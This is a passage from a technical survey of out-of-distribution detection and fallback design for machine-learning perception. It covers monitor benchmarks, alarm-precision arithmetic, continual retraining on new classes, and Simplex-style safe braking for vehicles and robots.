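In *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues at Vanderbilt University used a network that compresses and reconstructs an image, and measured unfamiliarity by the reconstruction error. For each of three image collections, they trained the network on six classes and tested it on all ten. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input from an unseen class scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen input from a known class. A value of 0.5 is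 no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUROC for detecting unseen classes was about 0.94 for handwritten digits, 0.84 for photographed house numbers and only 0.69 for small photographs of animals and vehicles. The same method was better at detecting a change of style, separating plain black-and-white digits from digits on coloured backgrounds with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Cai and colleagues note that other methods did better on unseen classes, and that they chose a small network so that the monitor could run in real time.

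In an earlier test from the same university, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) calculated a separate p-value for every possible label of a German traffic sign (*Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*). Their monitor keeps each label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε. If one label remains, the system uses it. If several remain, the monitor raises an alarm, and if none remains, the sign may be unlike anything in the training data. For one picture of a left-turn sign, an ε of 0.001 left four labels, 0.003 left two, and 0.018 left only the correct one. This test does not measure how well the monitor detects unseen classes, although it is easy to mistake for one that does.

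The set of labels that the monitor keeps for an input should omit the correct one in at most a share ε of cases. With ε at 1% and a score based on the labels of the nearest training examples, the correct label was missing for 1.1% of the test images, and 3.5% of the images were left with more than one label. With ε at 2%, the correct label was missing for 2% of the images, and 0.2% were left with more than one. On sensor data from a wall-following robot, where the classifier was only 87% accurate, the same score with ε at 1% left several labels for 63% of the readings. The guarantee held well in both cases, but the monitor would have raised an alarm for most of the robot's readings.

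All the test signs belonged to the 43 classes in the training data, so the experiment did not measure how often the monitor would detect a sign from an unseen class. The guarantee does not apply to such a sign either, because no set of known labels can contain its correct label.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when more data is enough to train a better monitor. They call detection learnable if some training method's error rate approaches the best achievable rate as the number of known-class examples grows, whatever the unseen classes are. They proved that detection is not learnable without restrictions on the unseen classes.

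The proof depends on overlap between the classes, where some images could equally well come from a known class or an unseen one, such as a distant shape that might be a bicycle or a scooter. A monitor can avoid errors on the known class by accepting all such images, or on the unseen class by rejecting them all, but it can't do both. The best compromise depends on how common the unseen class is, and the training data contain no information about that.

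Fang and colleagues showed that even when known and unseen classes never overlap, detection is learnable for monitors based on ordinary fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so the result is of little practical use. They conclude that we should not expect one detection method to work everywhere. Their theory is more favourable when the unseen classes differ clearly from the known ones in both kind and style.

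Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that the theory had been too pessimistic. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may differ between environments. Detection remains impossible in general when the classes merely do not overlap, but it becomes learnable if known and unseen classes are at least some known distance τ apart. The monitor then accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an object of an unseen class, because none lies that close to a known one, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the known classes.

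This distance-based monitor has a guarantee if the developer knows τ. There may be no gap between a scooter and a bicycle at dusk. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical monitors may do well on benchmarks because the data happen to have convenient properties, such as a gap.

### Results on shared benchmarks

OpenOOD, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, runs many detection methods on the same data. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated "near" test sets, which contain unseen classes similar in style to the known ones, from "far" test sets, which also look obviously different. For a car's classifier, an unfamiliar kind of scooter would belong in a near set and a page of handwriting in a far one.

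*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of the benchmark, tests nearly 40 methods on networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The known-class test set has 45,000 pictures. The near group has 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories, plus 5,879 that researchers selected by hand. The far group consists of plants from a nature website, close-ups of textures, and varied web photographs. Developers tune their methods on separate images whose classes do not appear in the test. In the first version, some of the "unseen" test classes had also been available for training, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

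Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on all the collections, and that the AUROC was often much lower on the near group than on the far group. On ImageNet, part of that difference arises because they sorted the collections by how difficult they were for the detectors. They sorted the smaller CIFAR collections by content, with other everyday objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenery in the far group.

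Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic version of the test, in which familiar objects under changed conditions count as known. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the ImageNet version as adding pictures with corruptions such as blur, pictures in other styles such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A monitor should accept a blurred picture of a dog but still reject a picture of an animal from an unseen class. Zhang and colleagues report that this was a significant challenge for every method.

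For a machine, the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is more useful than the AUROC. Li and colleagues measured it in 2025 for 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set so that 5% of known-class pictures caused an alarm. Four scores from the last layer, including the softmax and energy scores, missed more than 60% of the unseen-class pictures on average. Their average detection rate was therefore below 40%. (Readers who compare studies should check the definition of "FPR@95". Li and colleagues use it for this miss rate, but Zhang and colleagues count unseen classes as the positives, so in their work it is the false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%.)

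For near classes, Li and colleagues also estimated how much a better score could help. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unseen classes using labelled examples of both, which no real monitor would have. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best real method did worse. A more complex classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so this result is not a strict upper limit for monitors using those features.

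### How many alarms are justified

Whether a given detection rate is good enough depends on u, the share of inputs from unseen classes. Let d be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The precision of the monitor is

precision = du / (du + f(1 − u)).

A good monitor might detect 90% of inputs from unseen classes (d = 0.9) and raise false alarms on 5% of other inputs (f = 0.05). If 500 of 10,000 inputs come from unseen classes (u = 0.05), the monitor detects 450 of them, misses 50, and raises 475 false alarms, so about 49% of its alarms are justified. If only 10 of the 10,000 come from unseen classes (u = 0.001), it detects nine of them but raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are justified.

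| Share of unseen-class inputs (u) | Detection rate | Justified alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 200 | 475 | 30% | 300 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 40 | 495 | 7.5% | 60 |
| 0.001 | 40% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% | 6 |

The rows with a detection rate of 40% describe a monitor slightly better than the average that Li and colleagues measured. At u = 0.05, this monitor misses 300 objects in 10,000, and less than a third of its alarms are correct.

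A monitor's alarms are more likely to be correct when unseen classes are frequent, but the monitor also misses more objects. False alarms are the main problem when unseen classes are rare. If a car stopped for every alarm at u = 0.001, more than 98% of its stops would be unnecessary, even with the better monitor.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at u = 0.001 and d = 0.9, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one in 1,110 known-class inputs. A conformal monitor needs at least that many calibration examples to guarantee such a rate. In practice, the detection rate would also fall, because the monitor would miss more objects from unseen classes.

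It also helps to measure how the alarms affect the classifier's output. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) treats a monitor as a wrapper that withholds doubtful labels. The rest of the system can handle a withheld label more easily than a wrong one. The paper separates the withheld labels that were wrong from those that were correct, because withholding a correct label is a drawback of the monitor.

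Suppose that the classifier is 99% accurate on known classes, and that the better monitor raises an alarm for 5% of known-class inputs whether or not their labels are right. If 5% of inputs come from unseen classes (u = 0.05), the monitor withholds 455 wrong labels and 470 correct ones per 10,000 inputs, or about one correct label for each wrong one. This reduces the wrong labels passed on from 5.95% to 1.4% of inputs. At u = 0.001, the monitor withholds 14 wrong labels and 495 correct ones, or about 35 correct labels for each wrong one, and reduces the wrong labels passed on only from 1.10% to 0.96% of inputs.

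These figures are per input. For a camera that produces 30 frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1.5 false alarms a second. Designers of moving systems therefore combine evidence from several frames before letting a monitor intervene.

### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the poor results arise because the monitors measure the wrong things. A score from the last layer measures whether the network is uncertain about which known label to assign, and a distance in the inner layers measures whether an input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input belongs to an unseen class, which is what the developer wants to know.

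Experiments showed that networks can be uncertain about pictures of known classes and confident about pictures of unseen ones. Some ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label is right. Networks were uncertain about these pictures, although their classes were known, and last-layer scores barely separated them from pictures of unseen classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, an unseen class, as about pictures of known classes.

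Distance-based monitors can miss an unseen class that resembles a training class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had almost the same features.

One proposed remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about a collection of sample outliers. In tests, this improved detection on most of the collections tried, but it cut accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. A car trained this way might detect more objects from unseen classes, such as scooters, but misread more signs in the rain. Another remedy is to add a "none of these" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class,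 recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A "none of these" class therefore works for outliers that resemble its training examples, but developers cannot collect examples of everything a car may meet.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) reported more optimistic results in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* Networks with higher closed-set accuracy also tended to detect unseen classes better, and with a well-trained network, a simple last-layer score could compete with specialised methods. If this pattern holds, monitors will improve as classifiers do, without any new kind of score. Li and colleagues agree that larger networks with more training data detect more, but found that progress on near classes was extremely slow.

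Both findings can be true. A network with many classes has to learn more features, and some of these will also distinguish unseen classes, but it may not learn the ones needed to detect the next unfamiliar object. The argument of Li and colleagues rules out relying on such a monitor alone. The monitor is still useful if the system can tolerate the false alarms, because even a detection rate of 40% catches 40% of the errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

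Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect the classifier's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. An alarm is unhelpful when the classifier correctly labels a stop sign in fog, even if the image is unlike the training data, but would be useful when the classifier mislabels a clear picture of a known sign. A monitor can therefore score well on an out-of-distribution benchmark without making the system much safer.

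This is a strong objection to benchmarks that reward a monitor for detecting fog. It has less force for unseen classes, because every label the classifier gives them is wrong, so detecting an unseen class also detects an error. A monitor on a physical machine arguably should flag only errors that could cause harm, since an alarm about a harmless confusion gains nothing and may cause an unnecessary stop. None of the benchmarks above weights errors by what the machine would do next.

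### Do open vocabularies remove the problem?

Vision-language models offer another way to handle unseen classes. A user can add a class by typing its name, without collecting pictures or retraining. The argument is that few classes remain unseen if the list of names can include every object a machine might meet.

Vision-language models choose from a list of names, so they give a wrong name to an object that isn't on the list. Maximum concept matching, one detection method for these models, compares an image with each name and applies softmax to the similarities, so it has the same limitation as the softmax score of an ordinary classifier. Longer lists led to more wrong names in tests by Miller and colleagues, although newer models may well do better than those they tested in 2024.

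A longer list of classes can still be worthwhile if it reduces u, the share of inputs from unseen classes, by enough to make up for the extra confusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that it cuts u from 0.05 to 0.01 but lowers closed-set accuracy from 99% to 97%. The error rate falls from 5.95% to 3.97%. If the longer list instead cut u from 0.001 to 0.0002, the same loss of accuracy would raise the error rate from 1.10% to 3.02%. A longer list therefore helps most where unseen classes are frequent.

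Some newer models need no list of classes because they generate free-text descriptions of images. Such a model might identify an electric scooter even if nobody had entered that name. A correct description would solve the classifier's part of the problem, but the planner must still convert it into a speed and a distance, and a planner like Autoware's has rules for only a dozen labels. If it has no rule for scooters, someone has to decide in advance whether to treat them as bicycles, motorcycles or unknown objects. That decision is easier to make and check than a neural network's guess, but the planner still needs a safe default for descriptions that nobody anticipated.

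## Experiments with retraining while new classes keep arriving

Even if a monitor flags electric scooters every day for a year, the classifier will keep misclassifying them until engineers retrain it.

### The delay between first encounter and update

Before a retrained classifier can run on the machine, somebody has to notice the new class, collect and label examples, train the network and validate the result. Until then, the old classifier keeps running and mislabels every object of the new class in its input.

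For a rare class, collecting examples may be the slowest step in retraining. Suppose a developer wants 300 examples, the monitor detects 40% of the new objects, and a person labels each one it detects. The machine must then encounter 750 objects of the new class. The classifier mislabels all of them, and the monitor raises no alarm for 450. A household robot that encounters three such objects a day needs 250 days to collect the examples. Even with a detection rate of 90%, it needs 111 days.

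Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how slow labelling affects accuracy. Their network predicted labels for a changing stream of images, one batch at a time, and received the correct labels a fixed number of batches later. On the largest collection, with 39 million images, it labelled 20.2% correctly when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 batches late. A delay of only ten batches (1,280 images) caused about half of that loss. On a collection of landmark pictures, a ten-batch delay lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and a further 90 batches lowered it by only another 1.5.

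More computing recovered only part of the loss. Botos and colleagues also tried 12 methods that learn from the newest images before their labels arrive, and none did better than waiting for the labels with the same amount of computing. Their own method retrains on stored, labelled images that resemble the newest ones. When labels arrived 100 batches late, it recovered 87% of the loss on the landmarks but only 16% on the largest collection. It would probably help least with a new class, because it would have no labelled images of that class to retrain on.

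### Catastrophic forgetting

The quickest way to add a class is to train the existing network on pictures of that class alone, but this can make the network lose its ability to recognize earlier classes, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error on the training pictures, and a network that answered "scooter" to everything would make no errors on pictures of scooters. In a car, this forgetting could do more harm than the missing class did, because a network that has learned to recognize scooters may no longer recognize stop signs.

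Retraining from scratch on old and new examples together keeps the classifier from forgetting old classes, but it is slow and requires the developer to keep all the old data. Replay, which mixes some stored examples of old classes into each round of training, takes less time and storage. Developers can also freeze the inner layers so that the features of old classes cannot change.

Monitors can also forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag everything else, on one task after another. Without protection against forgetting, one detector's forgetting measure (usually defined as the average fall from a task's best earlier score) reached 46.7 in one scenario. Replay usually reduced forgetting substantially. In *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for the visual inspection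 of industrial products, methods designed for continual learning raised the average AUROC from 0.588, little better than chance, to 0.737 and reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 0.088 to 0.027.

Low forgetting is useful only if the detector learned its tasks. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), forgetting on one industrial collection was zero for a detector with a frozen feature network and only 0.023 for a detector with replay. A third detector improved on its earlier tasks, but its AUROC was near chance throughout, so it had learned little that it could forget.

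A system can also be good at flagging unseen classes but bad at retaining old ones. In a comparison of object detectors in *EW-DETR* (2026), an existing detector called PROB scored 66.67 for handling unknown objects but 0.61 for retaining old classes, while the paper's new method scored 75.69 for retention without storing old pictures. PROB normally relies on stored pictures for replay, according to *REAL-OW* (2026), which describes another detector that works without them. Avoiding storage matters for a household robot because its owner may not want it to keep pictures of the home.

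### Open-world recognition

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defined detecting, labelling and learning new classes as a single problem. A solution needs a classifier that can output "unknown", a process for labelling the unknown inputs, and a way to add the new classes without retraining the whole system. Bendale and Boult wanted to automate every step eventually, but assumed for the time being that people would supply the labels.

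Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, stores the average features μ(i) of each class and gives an input x the score

f(i) = C × (1 − ‖Wx − Wμ(i)‖ / τ),

where W is a matrix learned from the initial classes, τ is a distance limit and C is a positive constant. The score is positive only if x lies within τ of the class average, measured after multiplying both by W. If no class has a positive score, the algorithm returns "unknown". To add a class, it averages the features of the labelled examples and puts the result on the list.

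Learning the matrix W took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding a class afterwards was fast enough to do in real time. Adding a class does not change the averages of the old classes, so the algorithm avoids the usual kind of forgetting, although it can still assign objects from an old class to a similar new one. W also never adapts, so it may separate the first 200 classes well but not the next 300.

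Bendale and Boult tested Nearest Non-Outlier on ImageNet. They learned W from 200 classes, added 300 more in steps, and then mixed in pictures from 500 unseen classes. The algorithm improved on an ordinary nearest-average classifier, which cannot label an input "unknown", by almost 74%. In a smaller test, putting a threshold on the ordinary classifier's softmax score hardly helped.

A later robotics paper, *Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019), combined this approach with a deep network and replaced the human labeller with web searches for the names and pictures of new classes. This saves labour, but a wrong search result becomes a wrong training label.

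### The active monitoring algorithm

Lukina and colleagues built a similar cycle around a neural network in 2021, and Konstantin Kueffner joined them for an extended version in 2023. A monitor and an adaptable copy of the network run beside the original. When the monitor raises an alarm, a person supplies the correct label, and the algorithm uses it to update either the monitor or the copy.

To build the monitor, the algorithm passes the training examples through the network and records their features in one of the last layers. It compresses the features into fewer dimensions and groups the examples of each class into clusters. The earlier box monitor could only tell whether an input fell inside a cluster's box. The new monitor measures how far the input is from the cluster's centre:

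d(p, B) = max over i of |c(i) − p(i)| / r(i).

Here p is the compressed feature list of the input, c is the centre of cluster B, and r(i) is the radius of the cluster's box in dimension i. If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 for every class.

Suppose the network labels an object with features (5, 16) "bicycle". One bicycle cluster has its centre at (4, 10) and radii of 2 and 5. The deviations are |4 − 5|/2 = 0.5 and |10 − 16|/5 = 1.2, and the distance is the larger of these, 1.2. Another bicycle cluster has its centre at (9, 15) and radii of 2 and 4, which gives deviations of 2 and 0.25 and a distance of 2. The smaller distance, 1.2, exceeds 1, so the monitor raises an alarm and a person looks at the picture.

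If the person answers "bicycle", the alarm was false. The algorithm tolerates some false alarms, but once the monitor's precision falls below 0.9, it recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + (d − old threshold) × s*/s.

Here s is the number of labelled examples of that class so far, and s* is the number the developer considers enough to learn a class. With s* = 300 and s = 1,200, the threshold for bicycles rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.05. The fraction s*/s keeps a single odd bicycle from loosening the monitor too much. It offers less protection for a newly learned class, because s is still close to s* and one false alarm can raise the threshold to 1.2. The rule never lowers a threshold, so the monitor can only become more tolerant until the next retraining.

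If the person answers "scooter", the alarm was justified, and the algorithm stores the picture. The algorithm then retrains the network if it has s* labelled examples of a new class, or if the network's accuracy has fallen below 95% of its original value. Lukina and colleagues normally set s* to 5% of the average number of training examples per class. A network that was 99% accurate could fall to 94.05%, an almost sixfold increase in its error rate, before the accuracy condition triggered retraining. The algorithm measures accuracy only on inputs that raised an alarm and received a label from a person, so it does not count errors that the monitor misses.

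To retrain the network, the algorithm replaces its output layer with one that includes the new class and trains on the old and new examples. It then rebuilds the monitor, because the old one has no cluster for scooters. Retraining can also shift the features of the old classes, so an ordinary bicycle may fall outside the old clusters.

### Results on five image collections

Lukina and colleagues tested the algorithm on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), German traffic signs, and handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST). They first trained the network on about half the classes in each collection, then gave it a stream containing all of them. They compared the distance monitor with a box monitor, a softmax monitor with a threshold of 0.9, and a monitor that raised alarms at random. Each monitor was limited to a number of labels equal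 to 5% of the training images, or 10% for EMNIST. The precision figures are averages over five runs.

| Collection | Known classes at start / total | Label budget | Distance monitor | Box monitor | Softmax monitor | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR10 | 5 / 10 | 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
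| Traffic signs | 22 / 43 | 1,960 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| EMNIST | 24 / 47 | 11,280 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The distance monitor had the highest precision on four collections, but on traffic signs, the collection closest to driving, it had the lowest precision of the three real monitors. Lukina and colleagues explain that traffic signs share many features, so once the network has learned most of them, an unfamiliar sign can lie very close to a known one.

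Higher precision did not always mean that the network learned more classes. On EMNIST, the network learned at most 42 of the 47 classes with the distance monitor but all 47 with every other monitor, including the random one. A monitor that flagged every input would find new classes fastest, as Lukina and colleagues point out, but it would waste most of its labels once the network had learned most classes. The distance monitor raised alarms less often as it adapted, and it needed the fewest labels on every collection except the traffic signs. The softmax monitor sometimes raised more alarms over time, probably because the network was less confident about newly learned classes.

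The precision figures also depend on how frequent unseen classes were. About half the inputs initially came from unseen classes, so even random alarms would have been right about half the time. At that share, a precision of 0.81 means the monitor was about 4.3 times as likely to flag a wrongly labelled input as a correctly labelled one. If only 5% of labels were wrong, the same ratio would give a precision of about 18%. This rough estimate is probably low, because the share of inputs from unseen classes fell as the network learned them.

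The next table compares the adapted network with one trained on all classes from the start. It also gives an estimate of the original network's accuracy on the whole stream without retraining, which is its accuracy on known classes multiplied by the fraction of classes that are known. This assumes that all classes are equally common, which is only roughly true of the traffic signs.

| Collection | Accuracy without retraining (estimated) | Accuracy after adaptation | Accuracy if trained on all classes | Time to retrain network / monitor |
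|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 26 s / 59 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 19 s / 45 s |
| CIFAR10 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 257 s / 2,477 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 228 s / 194 s |
| EMNIST | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 360 s / 347 s |

Retraining recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on digits and traffic signs, but only about a third of it on CIFAR10. One likely reason is that a new CIFAR10 class triggered retraining after about 50 labelled examples, while the network trained on all classes had 5,000 per class. Lukina and colleagues use the adapted network to help the monitor. They do not propose replacing the original classifier with it, and on CIFAR10 it would have been a poor replacement.

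Each update took between one and 46 minutes of computing on a laptop processor. On CIFAR10, rebuilding the monitor took nearly ten times as long as retraining the network, because the monitor used a slower method of compressing the features. Even 46 minutes would be a small delay for a household robot that needs months to collect its examples.

The 2023 version also adds the monitor's distance to the quantity that training minimises, so that examples of the same class move closer together and unseen classes are easier to detect. If the network's accuracy drops, the algorithm gives the distance less weight. With this change, the network learned up to 42 classes of traffic sign instead of 37, but the monitor's precision stayed at 0.67.

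### What labels cost when a class is rare

Lukina and colleagues assume that a person is always available to label an input, that the stream supplies enough examples, and that labels arrive in real time. The unseen classes were spread evenly over the stream, so the network collected examples of all of them at about the same rate. They present their results as evidence for settings with frequent unseen classes and leave rare unseen classes to future work.

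The number of labels a person must provide depends heavily on how often the new class appears. Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and all unseen-class inputs come from one new class. If that class makes up 5% of the inputs, the machine collects 300 examples of it after about 6,700 inputs, and a person has to check about 620 alarms. If it makes up 0.1%, collecting 300 examples takes about 333,000 inputs and produces about 17,000 alarms to check, nearly all of them false. At five seconds per label, the labeling time grows from 51 minutes to almost 24 hours.

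Inputs from unseen classes can also be frequent when each class is rare. If 50 new classes each make up 0.1% of the inputs, together they make up 5%, but none reaches 300 examples until about 333,000 inputs have passed. By then a person has checked about 31,000 alarms, and the classifier has mislabelled nearly 17,000 objects from unseen classes. Retraining therefore works best when a few new classes are common, such as when a city introduces electric scooters, and worst when the unseen inputs are spread across many rare classes.

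### Learning from few examples or without labels

Needing fewer examples would shorten the delay and leave fewer alarms to check. If five examples were enough, the person in the 0.1% case would check about 280 alarms instead of 17,000. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data*. Their system learns its first classes from plenty of data and each later class from a handful of examples. They argue that when labels are scarce, the network forgets more and is more likely to mistake an unseen class for a known one.

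One method gives each class a centre and a radius, and labels an input "unknown" if it lies outside the radius of the nearest class. A few examples give little information about how much a class varies, so the method also uses examples of other classes to limit the radius. In the reported experiments, it clearly outperformed earlier methods. But the radius depends on where the other known classes lie, and an unseen class may be closer than any of them.

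In category discovery, the new classes also come without labels. The network first learns some labelled classes, then receives unlabelled batches that mix old and new classes, and must group the inputs from new classes. In *PACO* (2026), it must also decide about each input as soon as it arrives, which is closer to what a moving machine has to do.

A network that retrains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026) explain in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* that if the network first mistakes scooters for bicycles, it will learn from them as bicycles and become more confident in the error. If it keeps no old pictures, it cannot go back and correct this. They therefore put doubtful inputs into a temporary category. They treat an input as doubtful if its two highest probabilities are close together or if two versions of the network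 disagree about it. For example, probabilities of 45% for "bicycle" and 40% for "motorcycle" give a relative gap of only (0.45 − 0.40)/0.40 = 0.125. The network can then learn that the object is unlike a truck without labelling it as either a bicycle or a motorcycle.

Methods for retraining as new classes arrive are improving gradually. *GOAL* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.1% less forgetting than an earlier method, Happy, but only a 3.2% improvement in discovering new classes. *OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) reports a highest average accuracy of 82.54% over four rounds of discovering and learning new classes, with a minimum of 65.87%.

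Even with perfect discovery, a person would still have to write a planner rule for each new class. But labelling could take much less work, because a person would label one group instead of, say, 40 separate pictures.

### What a stream of images leaves out

A retrained classifier also needs validation, and its average accuracy is a weak test. If the network learns to recognize scooters but its accuracy on pedestrians falls from 99% to 97%, the average may rise while errors on pedestrians triple. Engineers would have to test the old classes separately and, by the 3/p rule, start a new count of error-free inputs. They would also have to test the rest of the machine, because an update can introduce faults elsewhere, as one did to a driverless fleet's behavior near school buses. The retraining times that Lukina and colleagues measured do not include this validation.

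Most of these experiments also cover only part of what a real machine needs. *OpenHAIV* (2025) criticises existing work on open-world learning for addressing parts of the problem in isolation. *MAND* (2026), which recognises a person's activities from several body-worn sensors, notes that earlier open-world methods were designed only for images. A car with cameras, radar and lidar would have to keep all of them working together after each update.

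The experiments cannot measure safety because the network's labels do not control anything. In a fixed stream of images, unlike in a moving car, the next image is the same whether the network was right or wrong, and every mistake counts equally. The experiments can show that a network makes fewer mistakes after an update, but not how many collisions the update prevents or how many happen before it arrives.

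A person's label also comes too late to help the system respond to the object that caused the alarm. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 69 metres in the five seconds that a person might need to label a picture. Lukina and colleagues deliberately leave open what the system should do in the meantime.

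## Closed-loop experiments with fallback

A car must still steer and brake when it meets an object it cannot classify. It can do both safely without a correct label if its sensors locate the object and its response is suitable for any object. The response must also come in time, so researchers test it in closed-loop experiments, in which the system's actions change what its sensors record next.

### The Simplex architecture

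Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified routine prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, and checks that the program's output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system always sorts correctly, even if the fast program has many errors.

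No such quick check exists for the label of an object. But Sha points out that engineers who can't tell whether a command is correct may still know whether carrying it out would keep the machine within the limits of the simple controller. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is complex and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

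*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. In the version of the simplex architecture that *Certified Control* (2021) describes, the simple controller takes over at the boundary of the recoverable states. The fallback must therefore still work from the machine's state at the moment of switching. For example, even well-tested braking cannot stop a car travelling at 15 m/s before it hits a wall five metres away.

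For a car approaching a stationary object, the state consists of the speed v and the gap d. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate b, the state is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/(2b).

When braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to stop. The switch to the simple controller has to happen slightly earlier, because the complex controller stays active until the next check. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the car could cover 1.5 m, reach 15.3 m/s and then need 19.5 m to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over once the gap falls below about 21 m.

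This rule does not use the object's class, which makes it attractive for unseen classes, but it needs the gap and assumes that the object stays still. A lidar may measure the gap correctly whatever the label, while a camera network that has never seen such an object may not. For a moving object, the engineer also has to assume how fast it can go and how sharply it can turn. If one assumption covers every kind of object, the car has to keep a large distance from all of them. If the assumption depends on the label, it can be wrong for an object from an unseen class.

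An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, the fallback is a predefined roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify the fallback controller in advance by checking its commands during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The study did not address wrong labels from a classifier.

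Engineers must also choose how much to calculate in advance. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), switching rules that look only one control period ahead need little computation but can be too conservative. Other designs calculate during operation whether the machine can still recover. Some of these use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation takes too long.

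### The time budget

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar objects uses up part of the gap before the car reacts. If the monitor needs t seconds, the distance required is

d = vt + v²/(2b).

If a monitor needs one second of video, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 15 m before the monitor can raise an alarm, then about 19 m more while braking at 6 m/s². For the vehicle to stop in time, the object must look unfamiliar to the monitor from at least 34 m away, and the alarm must come before the gap shrinks to 19 m.

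| Speed | Time for the monitor | Braking rate | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m | 8 m | 18 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 1.5 m | 19 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 15 m | 19 m | 34 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 15 m | 37.5 m | 52.5 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 2.8 m | 64 m | 67 m |
| 100 km/h | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 28 m | 64 m | 92 m |

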